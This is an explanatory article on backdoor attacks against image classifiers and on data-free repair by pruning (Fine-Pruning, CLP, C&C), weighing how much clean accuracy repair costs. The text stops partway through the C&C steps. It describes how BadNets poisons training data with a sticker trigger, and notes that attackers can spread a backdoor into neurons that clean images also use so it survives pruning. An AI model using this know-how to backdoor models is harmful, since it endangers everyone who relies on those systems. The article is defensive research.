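# Backdoor removal and clean accuracy: what model repair costs, and how domain gaps affect the cost

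## Backdoors, repair by pruning, and how the cost is measured

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a machine-learning model give an output chosen by an attacker when a certain pattern or feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so its owner may use it for a long time without noticing the backdoor. Image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class on a fixed list, are a common target. The trigger may be a sticker on the photographed object, a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, a slight warp of the image, or a natural accessory such as glasses. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) catalogues all of these.

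Model repair means changing the weights or structure of a trained model to remove a backdoor. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts.) Many repair methods work by pruning, which sets chosen parts of the network to zero. The parts that carry the backdoor may also help the model classify ordinary pictures, so removing them can make the model misclassify pictures it used to get right. This loss may grow under a "domain gap", a loose term for several kinds of mismatch between sets of images. Testing whether it does requires knowing how a backdoor gets in, how pruning removes it, and what counts as a loss.

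### How a backdoor gets in, and why the buyer is left to repair it

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, implanted a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector by poisoning its training data. They copied some photographs of US road signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs in the copies, relabelled the stop signs that carried the square as speed-limit signs, and added the altered copies to the training set. Training adjusts the weights until the network reproduces the labels, whether or not they are correct, so the network learned the sign classes and also learned to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign.

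The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On clean photographs its accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. A buyer who tests the model on clean photographs therefore sees little sign of the backdoor, and cannot test it on triggered ones without knowing the trigger. The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

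Training from scratch on data known to be clean would solve the problem, but many buyers can't do it. Some outsourced the training because they lacked the computing power, and others downloaded a finished model. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) add in *PBP* that retention or privacy rules may make the original training data unavailable, leaving the owner with a small clean sample. They write about malware classifiers, but their argument applies to other models too. An owner who still has the original data, including the poisoned examples, would probably reintroduce the backdoor by retraining on it.

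Retraining only part of a network takes less computation than retraining all of it, but it can leave a backdoor in place. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs, kept its convolutional layers (which extract visual features), and retrained the later layers on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the yellow square was present. A US network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Most of the drop in the first network therefore came from the old backdoor, which still worked after the change of country and sign classes.

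Most repair methods need auxiliary data, a set of clean images used in the repair, but data-free methods need only the model's weights. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, count two pruning and compression methods as data-free: CLP (Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning), which removes the parts of the network that its weights make most sensitive, and C&C (Clean & Compact), which compresses the model. Anyone who has the model file can use a data-free method, but without data the defender cannot check during pruning whether accuracy has dropped.

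### Clean accuracy, attack success rate, and what one point is worth

Two numbers describe the outcome of a repair. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the class that the model assigns to picture $x$, let $y$ be the true class, let $T(x)$ be the same picture with the trigger added, and let $y_t$ be the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR), as Xu and colleagues define them, are

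$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr[\hat y(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[\hat y(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t].$$

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. The cost of a repair is the resulting drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

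The condition $y \neq y_t$ is easy to overlook, and the formula in Abbasi and colleagues' survey omits it. If the target class makes up 5% of the test set, a perfect model with no backdoor would score an ASR of 5% under that formula, simply by classifying the target class correctly. This difference matters when a repair is reported to reduce ASR to 2% or 3%.

Some papers combine ASR and clean accuracy into one score. Nguyen and colleagues use a "defense effectiveness rating", which in effect adds the fall in ASR to 1, subtracts any fall in clean accuracy, and halves the result. A repair that changes nothing scores 0.5, and so does one that cuts both ASR and clean accuracy by 50 points, though the resulting models would be very different. It is better to keep the two numbers separate when measuring how much clean accuracy a repair loses.

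Studies in this literature often use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built it from about ten hours of daytime video filmed from a car in Germany in March, October and November 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). The benchmark has 51,840 images in 43 classes of very uneven size, and speed limits account for a third of the signs. The test set has 12,630 images.

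One percentage point on that test set is therefore 126 images. In the benchmark's 2011 competition, the best entry, a committee of neural networks, scored 99.46%, and the average human scored 98.84%, a difference of about 78 images. A one-point drop in accuracy after a repair is larger than that difference.

The 126 images also show only about four physical signs. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which publishes the dataset, each training sequence holds 30 images of one sign, taken as the car approached. Stallkamp and colleagues sampled 30 images per sign throughout, so the whole test set covers about 421 signs. Errors therefore cluster by sign, and one overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the winning committee's mistakes. Misclassifying all 30 images of one sign lowers accuracy by 0.24 points, so a reported loss of two or three tenths of a point could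 come from a single sign.

### Fine-Pruning, an early repair method

In the last convolutional layer of their backdoored network, Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reasoned in *Fine-Pruning* that if the backdoor sits in neurons that clean pictures never activate, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can still find them by looking for neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures.

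A convolutional layer passes small filters over its input, and each filter produces one output map, called a channel. When Liu and colleagues prune a "neuron" in such a layer, they remove a whole channel.

1. The defender runs a set of clean images through the network and records the mean activation (output strength) of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Starting with the least active neuron, the defender removes neurons one at a time and measures clean accuracy after each removal.
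3. The defender stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount.
4. The defender fine-tunes what is left, which means training it a little further on clean images at a low learning rate.

Pruning first removes neurons that are idle on both clean and triggered images, so neither clean accuracy nor ASR changes. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and ASR falls while clean accuracy holds. Eventually it removes neurons that clean images need, clean accuracy drops, and the defender stops. The defender cannot measure ASR without the trigger, so a drop in accuracy is the only available signal to stop. This form of pruning therefore loses a little clean accuracy by design, and fine-tuning is meant to recover some of it.

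Fine-tuning cannot replace pruning, however. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes a neuron's weights only if some training image activates the neuron. Clean images don't activate the neurons that respond to the trigger, so fine-tuning on them leaves those neurons' weights unchanged.

For their traffic-sign test, Liu and colleagues used a network that both locates and classifies signs, with 6,889 training and 1,724 test photographs of US signs in three classes (stop, speed limit, warning). The trigger was again a Post-it note. The attack had no single target class, so any wrong answer on a triggered sign counted as a success. Liu and colleagues measured ASR as $1 - A_{\text{trig}}/A_{\text{clean}}$, where $A_{\text{trig}}$ and $A_{\text{clean}}$ are the accuracy on triggered and clean images. Their figures are therefore not comparable with an ASR computed by the formula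 given earlier.

Pruning alone, stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%, reduced ASR from 98% to 35%. In this test and two others, on faces and on speech, the backdoor stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, which suggests how much spare capacity these networks had. The full procedure reduced ASR from 99.1% to 28.8% and raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.3%. Fine-tuning without pruning left ASR at 92.1% but also raised clean accuracy, to 85.7%, so at least part of the full procedure's gain in clean accuracy came from the extra training.

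Under this formula, an ASR of 28.8% after repair is less bad than it looks. The model classified under 1% of triggered signs correctly before the repair and about 62% afterwards, as calculated from the reported figures. The ASR could not be expected to reach zero, because a sticker covers part of the sign and causes errors in networks without a backdoor too. When Gu and colleagues added the yellow square to the same kind of signs, the accuracy of their backdoor-free network fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, which comes to an ASR of about 9%.

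All of that is history. Attacks have changed since 2018, and an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons that clean images use. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, retested Fine-Pruning against six attacks on ResNet-18, a standard image network, and gave the defender 5% of the training data. They did this on GTSRB and on CIFAR-10, a general set of small pictures in ten classes. The averages over the six attacks were these:

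| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.73% | 93.48% | 99.71% | 19.57% |
| GTSRB | 94.23% | 94.83% | 98.95% | 65.36% |

On traffic signs (GTSRB), repair raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points, about 76 images, but the models kept about two thirds of their backdoor on average. The result depended heavily on the attack. ASR fell from 97% to 11% against WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warp of the image, but stayed at 100% against BadNets, which uses a plain sticker. Clean accuracy rose in both cases, so it does not show on its own whether a repair removed the backdoor or left it untouched.

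### A small network with one shared neuron

A network small enough to work through by hand is the easiest place to see why removing a backdoor can lower accuracy on clean inputs. The invented network used here distinguishes two German road signs, the red stop sign and the priority-road sign, a diamond with a yellow centre that gives the driver right of way. The attacker wants the network to classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as "priority road".

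The network has five neurons. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds the results, subtracts 0.5, and outputs "priority road" if the total is above zero and "stop" otherwise.

| Neuron | What activates it, and how strongly | Weight | Mean activation on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | nothing | any | 0 |
| Square | the trigger (1) | +2 | 0 |
| Yellow | priority-road signs and the trigger (0.5) | +4 | 0.25 |
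| Outline | a visible diamond outline (1) | +2 | 0.40 |
| Red | stop signs (1, or 0.5 if faded) | −2 | 0.45 |

The clean test set has 100 stop signs, 20 of them faded, and 100 priority-road signs, 20 of them with their outlines hidden by snow. For the snowy signs, the yellow neuron is the network's only evidence. Before pruning, the network classifies all 200 clean images correctly, but it misclassifies all 100 stop signs when the trigger square is added. A bright stop sign with the trigger scores 2 + 2 − 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which means "priority road".

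Now prune in order of mean activation, as in Fine-Pruning.

| Neurons removed so far | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| idle | 100% | 100% |
| idle, square | 100% | 20% |
| idle, square, yellow | 90% | 0% |
| idle, square, yellow, outline | 50% | 0% |

Removing the square neuron doesn't reduce clean accuracy, because no clean image ever activated it. Without it, the trigger works only on the 20 faded stop signs, where the yellow neuron still outweighs the weak red. To stop those last 20 attacks, the defender also has to remove the yellow neuron, but the network then misclassifies the 20 snowy priority-road signs as stop signs. The yellow neuron responds to both the trigger and a clean feature, so pruning can't remove one response without the other.

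The repair traces a curve on a plot with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and ASR on the vertical axis. The curve starts in the top right corner and drops straight down as ASR falls from 100% to 20% with no loss of accuracy. It then slants left, losing 10 points of accuracy as ASR falls the last 20 points. After that it runs flat along the bottom, where more pruning only reduces accuracy. Real networks have hundreds of channels per layer and smoother curves. The point where a repair stops on the curve affects the accuracy loss as much as the method does. A defender who tolerates a loss of 4 points stops before pruning the yellow neuron and is left with an ASR of 20%, while one who tolerates 10 points can remove the backdoor.

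Fine-tuning after pruning can restore clean accuracy without restoring the backdoor. Once the square and yellow neurons are gone, changing the constant from −0.5 to +0.5 is enough to bring clean accuracy back to 100% with ASR still at zero, because the model now classifies a sign with neither red nor an outline as priority road. But the clean images used for fine-tuning have to include some snowy signs; otherwise there are no mistakes to correct. Later methods try alternatives to deleting the shared neuron, such as weakening it or resetting its weights.

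### Three meanings of "domain gap"

"Repair costs more under a domain gap" sounds like one claim. It is at least three, since the phrase can refer to a mismatch at three different points, and an experiment that supports one of the claims may have no bearing on the others. (The term has further uses still. Xu and colleagues apply it to the shortfall of general-purpose vision-language models on specialised tasks, which concerns a different kind of defence.)

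The task gap is the difference between the general images used to develop or tune a repair method and a specialised task such as traffic signs. For example, a pruning threshold chosen on CIFAR-10 might be applied unchanged to a GTSRB classifier. The claim is that the same procedure removes more useful capacity from the sign model than from the general one, but the effect could go either way. Signs are simple, standardised objects, so a network of a given size may have more idle channels. But the speed-limit classes differ only in their digits, so losing a few channels might be enough to make the model confuse a 3 with an 8. Testing the claim requires running the same method on both tasks against the same attacks, and measuring ASR as well as clean accuracy, because a repair that fails to remove the backdoor can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged.

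The auxiliary-data gap is the difference between the auxiliary data and the data on which the model was trained. For example, an owner may want to repair a German sign classifier but have only clean photographs of Swedish signs. The claim here is that repairing a model with mismatched images lowers its clean accuracy more than repairing the same model with matched ones. The invented network suggests how that could happen. If the defender's clean set contains no snowy signs, removing the yellow neuron causes no measured loss, so the stopping rule allows it and the defender doesn't notice that clean accuracy has fallen by 10 points. A data-free method uses no auxiliary images, so this gap cannot explain why such a method does badly on traffic signs.

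Deployment shift is the difference between the training data and the inputs that the model meets in use. GTSRB contains only daylight pictures from three months of one year, and a car that relies on a GTSRB classifier may have to read signs on a January night. Almost any model loses accuracy under such conditions, repaired or not, so a low score from a repaired model in the dark proves little. The claim about repair is that the loss it causes is larger on the shifted inputs than on the ordinary test set:

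$$\left(\mathrm{CA}^{\text{shift}}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{CA}^{\text{shift}}_{\text{after}}\right) - \left(\mathrm{CA}^{\text{test}}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{CA}^{\text{test}}_{\text{after}}\right) > 0.$$

Checking this requires measuring the accuracy of the original and repaired models on both sets of images. In the invented network, removing the square and yellow neurons without fine-tuning lowers accuracy on the test set by 10 points. If a hard winter hides the outlines of 60 priority-road signs instead of 20, the original model still scores 100% on the road, but the repaired one scores 70%, a drop of 30 points.

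## How CLP prunes the most sensitive channels

CLP (Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning) uses only the model's weights to choose which channels to remove, whereas Fine-Pruning runs clean images through the model. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) notes that a trigger is a small change to a picture, in some tests a patch of three by three pixels, with a very large effect on the output. If certain channels carry that effect, they must react unusually strongly to small changes in the input. The weights limit how strongly each channel can react, so a defender could calculate that limit and delete the channels where it is abnormally high, without having seen the trigger.

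### Measuring how sensitive a channel can be

The usual measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant. A function $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. The Lipschitz constant of $g$ is the smallest $L$ that satisfies this, which is the largest factor by which $g$ can magnify a change in its input.

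Suppose a channel computes $3a - 4b$ from the brightness of two pixels, $a$ and $b$. Its Lipschitz constant is 5, the length of the vector $(3, -4)$. Raising $a$ by 0.6 and lowering $b$ by 0.8 is a change of length 1, and it raises the output by 5. Raising $a$ by 0.8 and $b$ by 0.6 is also a change of length 1, but it leaves the output unchanged because $3(0.8) - 4(0.6) = 0$. The constant measures only the largest effect a change of length 1 can have, so the output of a channel with a high constant may still barely respond to most changes.

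Zheng and colleagues define the channel Lipschitz constant (CLC) as the Lipschitz constant of the whole path from the input image to one channel's output. For channel $k$ in layer $l$ that path is

$$F_k^{(l)} = f_k^{(l)} \circ \phi \circ f^{(l-1)} \circ \cdots \circ \phi \circ f^{(1)},$$

where each $f$ is a linear step such as a convolution and $\phi$ is the activation function applied between steps.

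The exact constant of such a path is generally too hard to compute, but an upper bound is easy. A chain of functions cannot magnify a change by more than the product of their separate constants. The activation function here is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero; its constant is 1, so it drops out. The constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, $\sigma(W)$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Multiplying these gives the upper bound of the channel Lipschitz constant (UCLC):

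$$\mathrm{CLC}_k^{(l)} \;\le\; \mathrm{UCLC}_k^{(l)} = \|w_k^{(l)}\|_2 \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)}),$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ is the row of weights that belongs to channel $k$.

This bound can be far above the true constant because it assumes that every layer passes on exactly the kind of change that the next layer magnifies most. If the layer before the two-pixel channel could only raise $a$ and $b$ in the ratio 4 to 3, the channel would never respond, but its bound would still contain the factor 5.

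All channels in a layer share the same product over the earlier layers. CLP compares channels only within a layer, so it drops this product and scores each channel by its own weights. For a convolution, writing out the full matrix for sliding a filter across an image takes a lot of time and memory, so Zheng and colleagues arrange the filter's weights in a smaller table and take the spectral norm of that. For example, a filter that covers three by three pixels in 64 input channels has 576 weights, which fill a table of 64 rows and 9 columns. This approximation can fall below the true norm, so CLP's score is no longer strictly an upper bound, but they report that it works acceptably in their experiments.

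Batch normalisation also enters the score. Most modern image networks place this step straight after a convolution. It rescales each channel's output $z$ to

$$\gamma_k\,\frac{z - m_k}{r_k} + \beta_k,$$

where $m_k$ and $r_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's output, as estimated during training, and $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are learned. Subtracting or adding a constant doesn't affect sensitivity, but multiplying by $\gamma_k / r_k$ does. *MARS* (2025), a defence for federated learning that also relies on Lipschitz constants, uses the same factor for this step. Zheng and colleagues treat the convolution and the normalisation as one linear layer, so the score of channel $k$ becomes

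$$q_k = \frac{|\gamma_k|}{r_k}\,\sigma(W_k),$$

with $W_k$ the table of filter weights. The model file stores all of these numbers, which keeps the method data-free.

For a given $\gamma_k$, dividing by $r_k$ raises a channel's score when its output varies little across the training images. If $\gamma_k$ is 1, the two-pixel channel scores 2.5 when its output has a standard deviation of 2, and 10 when the standard deviation is 0.5. A channel that is nearly constant on most training images can therefore get a high score unless training has also made $\gamma_k$ small. Such a channel might respond only to the trigger, but it might equally be a clean channel that responds to one rare road sign, in which case pruning it could reduce clean accuracy.

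### What the score is meant to track

The quantity that a defender would really like to know is how much each channel reacts to the trigger. Zheng and colleagues call it the trigger-activated change (TAC). For a set of test images $D$, with $T(x)$ again the image $x$ with the trigger added,

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(T(x)) \right\|_2.$$

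Trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average distance between a channel's output on a clean image and its output on the same image with the trigger added. Only someone who has the trigger can compute it, so it is useful for research but not for defence.

The definition of the Lipschitz constant links the two quantities directly:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)} \;\le\; \mathrm{CLC}_k^{(l)} \cdot \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\|x - T(x)\|_2.$$

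When the trigger is small, the last factor is small, so only a channel with a large constant can react strongly to the trigger. But the inequality doesn't guarantee that such a channel will. It may barely react to this particular trigger, just as the two-pixel channel did not respond to one of the two changes above. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether high scores identify the channels that react to the trigger.

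To test whether UCLC tracks TAC, Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor and plotted the two measures against each other for every channel in each layer. They describe the correlation as strong. In some layers, a few channels had much higher TAC than the rest, and most of these also had abnormally high UCLC. This is encouraging, but the plots cover only one network and one attack, which uses the simplest kind of patch trigger.

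Later researchers have questioned this match. *MARS* points out that CLP relies on an observed correlation, with no mathematical guarantee. Iwahana and colleagues group CLP with several other methods whose channel scores often agree poorly with the true TAC values. Both groups propose their own methods, so they have a reason to find fault with CLP, but the inequality makes their criticism plausible.

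### The pruning rule

CLP treats each convolutional layer separately. For a layer with $K$ channels it works like this:

1. Compute the score $q_k$ of every channel.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the $K$ scores.
3. Mark every channel with $q_k > \mu + u\,s$, where $u$ is a number that the defender chooses.
4. After all layers have been through this, set the weights of the marked channels to zero.

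CLP makes no other changes to the model and, unlike Fine-Pruning, does not fine-tune it to recover lost accuracy. It is also fast because it doesn't run any images through the network. In a timing test on ResNet-18, CLP took 2.87 seconds on a CPU, while the methods that train on 500 images took between 12 and 26 seconds on a GPU.

Dropping the shared product earlier does not change which channels CLP prunes. A common factor that multiplies every score in a layer also multiplies their mean and standard deviation, so the same channels exceed the pruning threshold.

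In a hypothetical layer of 128 channels, the scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. One channel responds to the trigger and scores 2.4. Two channels useful for clean inputs score 1.7 and 1.5, and the rest are closer to the mean. With $u = 3$, the threshold is 1.0 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6.

| $u$ | Threshold | Trigger channel (2.4) | Clean channel (1.7) | Clean channel (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
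| 2 | 1.4 | pruned | pruned | pruned |
| 3 | 1.6 | pruned | pruned | kept |
| 5 | 2.0 | pruned | kept | kept |
| 8 | 2.6 | kept | kept | kept |

At $u = 2$, CLP removes the trigger channel and both clean channels. At $u = 3$, it removes the trigger channel and one clean channel. At $u = 5$, it removes only the trigger channel, which is the ideal result, and any $u$ from 3.5 up to just below 7 would do the same. At $u = 8$, it leaves the backdoor in place.

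The defender doesn't know any of this, because the scores don't show which channels are "trigger" and which are "clean". The window exists only because the trigger channel scores higher than the clean channels. If the trigger channel scored 1.65, any value of $u$ that removed it would also remove the clean channel at 1.7.

### The 2022 experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on two general image sets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The network was ResNet-18 throughout. They trained the backdoored models on about 95% of the training data, by default with 10% of it poisoned, and ran seven attacks on each dataset. Four other repair methods, including Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning, received 1% of the training data as clean images (500 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on Tiny ImageNet). CLP received none. The averages over the seven attacks were these:

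| Dataset | $u$ | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 94.03% | 93.36% | 98.72% | 2.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5 | 63.43% | 62.39% | 97.47% | 1.89% |

On CIFAR-10, the repair removed nearly all of the backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 points, about 0.7% of the models' accuracy before repair. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 1.04 points, or about 1.6% of its earlier level. Zheng and colleagues computed ASR on triggered images from outside the target class, so the low values are not an artefact of the formula.

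On Tiny ImageNet, almost all of CLP's loss in clean accuracy came from the three attacks that generate a different trigger for each image. CLP lost 1.2, 2.3 and 3.0 points against those attacks, but only 0.05 to 0.23 points against the four that use a fixed trigger. The pattern is much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the largest loss, 1.25 points, came from a clean-label attack, which leaves the labels of the poisoned images unchanged.

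CLP also compared well with other methods. Fine-Pruning lost 3.21 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and left an average ASR of 39%; on Tiny ImageNet it lost 4.48 points and left an average ASR of 47%. The CIFAR-10 figures for two other methods, Neural Attention Distillation and Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), are identical to two decimal places for three of the seven attacks, in both accuracy and ASR. This looks like a copying error. It doesn't affect CLP's own figures, but it makes the ranking of the methods less reliable.

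A further test kept $u$ at 3 and varied the share of poisoned training data across three rates for five of the CIFAR-10 attacks. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.64 points in one set of results, which repeats figures from the main experiment, and by 1.17 and 1.52 points in the other two. The largest single loss was 3.75 points, from 94.46% to 90.71%, against the clean-label attack at 5% poisoning. ASR stayed at about 10% or below in every case. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the poisoning rate makes little difference, which is fair for backdoor removal. However, their headline clean-accuracy loss of 0.67 points comes from the most favourable of the settings they tried.

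### How easy is it to choose $u$?

CLP's only setting is $u$, so the case for the method depends heavily on how much the choice of $u$ affects the results. Zheng and colleagues describe CLP as robust to this choice. Their evidence comes from CIFAR-10 models, where they lowered $u$ from 10 to 0 and measured clean accuracy and ASR. ASR dropped quickly to near zero, and clean accuracy began to fall only at lower values of $u$. Values between those two points remove the backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy, like the range from 3.5 to 7 in the invented layer.

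The width of the workable range for $u$ depends on the attack. Against a blended trigger, any $u$ between 3 and 5 worked about equally well. The range was narrowest for the clean-label attack, though $u = 3$ still gave an acceptable result. The paper suggests the range may be narrower because this attack's trigger channels don't score as far above the others.

At the far end of the curves, where $u = 0$, the threshold is the mean itself, so CLP removes roughly half of every layer and the model breaks down. For some attacks, ASR then rose back to 100%. A broken network may assign every image to the same class, and if that is the target class, the formula counts every triggered image as a successful attack even though the backdoor hasn't recovered. A high ASR after pruning is therefore ambiguous without the clean accuracy.

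The best $u$ depends on the network as well as the attack. Zheng and colleagues ran BadNets on six architectures and found that a $u$ of 3 to 4 generally worked. For VGG-16 the best value was about 9, which did not work on the other networks. Part of the reason $u$ doesn't transfer may be that the number of channels in a layer limits how far a score can lie above the mean. With the standard deviation as CLP defines it, the limit for a layer of $K$ channels is $\sqrt{K-1}$ standard deviations. VGG-16's first two convolutional layers have 64 channels each, so their limit is 7.9, and at $u = 9$ CLP cannot prune any of their channels, whatever their weights.

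Zheng and colleagues set $u$ to 5 on Tiny ImageNet, above the 3 to 4 they recommend across architectures. All of their published curves are for CIFAR-10, so we can't tell how wide the safe range is on Tiny ImageNet, or how much clean accuracy the model would have lost there at $u = 3$. They also give no rule for setting $u$ on a new dataset, so someone with a traffic-sign classifier has to guess whether it is more like the CIFAR-10 case or the Tiny ImageNet case. In the invented layer, that guess determines whether CLP prunes the clean channel at 1.7.

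Researchers can choose $u$ by comparing results on test data. BackdoorBench's *defense.clp*, the implementation of CLP in a public library for testing attacks and defences, lets the user set a range for $u$ and the number of values to try. It loads triggered test data and reports ASR and clean accuracy for the chosen thresholds. This is a sensible way to study CLP, but a defender who has no images cannot do the same, so a result obtained with a well-chosen $u$ is closer to what CLP can achieve than to what such a defender should expect.

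Sometimes no value of $u$ works well. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes tests of CLP on models built by transfer learning, in which a classifier trained on a new task uses features from a ready-made encoder. The backdoor could be in the encoder, in the data for the new task, or in both. The researchers applied CLP to whichever part of the model the attack called for, an advantage that a real defender lacks, and tried a range of values for $u$. None gave both a low ASR and high accuracy for any of the threat types.

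### Why the rule can cost clean accuracy

Fine-Pruning measures, if only roughly, whether clean images use a channel. The CLP score measures only how strongly a channel can respond to the input, not whether clean images use it or what later layers do with the response. The network might therefore classify just as well without one channel but lose a whole class without another that has the same score. Zheng and colleagues draw a related contrast with ANP, which measures how far the model's output moves when a channel is disturbed, and they regard their own measure as closer to the essence of a backdoor. They may be right, but the CLP score can't identify which of two deletions would reduce clean accuracy less.

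A clean channel can also be sensitive for good reason, because telling apart two classes that look almost alike requires a large response to a small difference. German speed-limit signs can differ by only a few strokes of a digit, and a channel that detects those strokes could plausibly score high. This is a conjecture, since the 2022 experiments did not include traffic signs. If it is right, pruning such channels is one way a task gap could make CLP reduce clean accuracy more.

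The rule also prunes models that have no backdoor, because it removes channels that are unusual within their layer, and most layers have a few. If the scores in each layer of a clean ResNet-18 were normally distributed, about six or seven of its 4,800 convolutional channels would exceed the threshold by chance at $u = 3$, and about 110 at $u = 2$. Real scores may not be normally distributed, and a longer upper tail would raise these numbers.

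A clean model can lose more useful channels than a backdoored one. If an ordinary channel that scores 1.0 replaces the trigger channel in the invented layer, the mean hardly changes, but the standard deviation falls from 0.20 to about 0.16 because the trigger channel's extreme score had been inflating it. With $u = 3$, the threshold drops from 1.6 to 1.46, and CLP deletes both high-scoring clean channels, at 1.7 and 1.5. The channel at 1.5 survived in the backdoored version. Zheng and colleagues report results only for backdoored models, so their experiments don't measure how much accuracy a clean model would lose if its owner ran CLP as a precaution. This gap matters because many owners would run CLP without knowing whether their model has a backdoor.

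*MARS* notes that pruning too much harms clean accuracy and pruning too little leaves a high ASR. Every pruning method faces this trade-off in some form. A defender who uses Fine-Pruning can stop when clean accuracy falls, but CLP uses no data, so a defender who relies on it cannot tell whether accuracy has fallen by half a point or by twenty. A few hundred labelled clean images would reveal a large drop, but the repair would then no longer be data-free. Some backdoors are also spread over many channels, so pruning the sensitive ones harms clean accuracy.

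The measured losses were small, however. Across the fourteen models in the main 2022 experiments, CLP never lowered clean accuracy by more than about three points, and the typical loss was below one point. The worst loss in the poisoning-rate test was 3.75 points. The objections explain how CLP can do damage but don't establish that it usually does. A network like ResNet-18 has so many channels that it can probably lose a handful of good ones without much harm. The evidence is weakest on the choice of $u$, because the published values were chosen by people who could measure the outcome, and they were tested on general images.

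### LPP, a successor to CLP

In 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced LPP, a successor that Xu and colleagues describe as an improved version of CLP. It still prunes neurons according to differences in their sensitivity, so the same basic objection applies, that a sensitive neuron may be useful. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, LPP left an average ASR of 28.8%, compared with 34.6% for CLP, but it lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points instead of 1.9. On those averages, an owner who mainly wants to protect clean accuracy would do better with CLP.

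## How C&C removes a backdoor by compressing the model

CLP deletes only a few channels, so the network stays almost as large as before. *Clean and Compact* (Phan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes C&C, a data-free repair designed to also make the model smaller and faster. C&C weakens the strongest components of each layer, which is meant to remove the backdoor, and deletes the weakest ones, which saves memory and computation. Most of the cleaning comes from the weakening rather than the compression, although the name suggests otherwise.

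### Splitting a layer into components

Any matrix $W$ can be written as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each part, or component, measures how much of the pattern $v_i$ an input contains, multiplies that amount by $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along the direction $u_i$. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, and the largest is the spectral norm that CLP uses. A component usually involves many channels, so a backdoor spread thinly over many channels might still be contained in one or two components.

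The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional table $\mathcal{W}$, with $O$ output channels, $I$ input channels and filters of $K$ by $K$ pixels. C&C splits it with the Tucker-2 decomposition, which extends the same idea to such tables:

$$\mathcal{W} = \mathcal{G} \times_1 U_1 \times_2 U_2.$$

Here $\times_n$ means multiplication along the $n$-th dimension. $U_1$ holds patterns across the output channels, $U_2$ holds patterns across the input channels, and the core $\mathcal{G}$ connects them. Each layer has one list of singular values for the output side and one for the input side.

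The factored layer works like three smaller convolutions in a row. If C&C keeps $R_1$ components on the output side and $R_2$ on the input side, the layer needs $IR_2 + R_1R_2K^2 + OR_1$ weights. This is fewer than in the original layer only if C&C drops enough components. For example, an ordinary layer with 128 channels on each side and three-by-three filters has 147,456 weights. Keeping 64 components on each side reduces this to 53,248, but keeping all 128 would raise it to 180,224.

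The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Factor every convolutional layer and collect its singular values.
2. Normalise them as $\tilde\sigma_i = (\sigma_i - \mu)/s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are their mean and standard deviation.
3. Weaken every component whose normalised value exceeds a threshold $\tau$, first on the output side and then on the input side.
4. Rank the original singular values of all layers together and delete the smallest until the model reaches a chosen compression ratio.
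5. Fine-tune the result on synthetic images.

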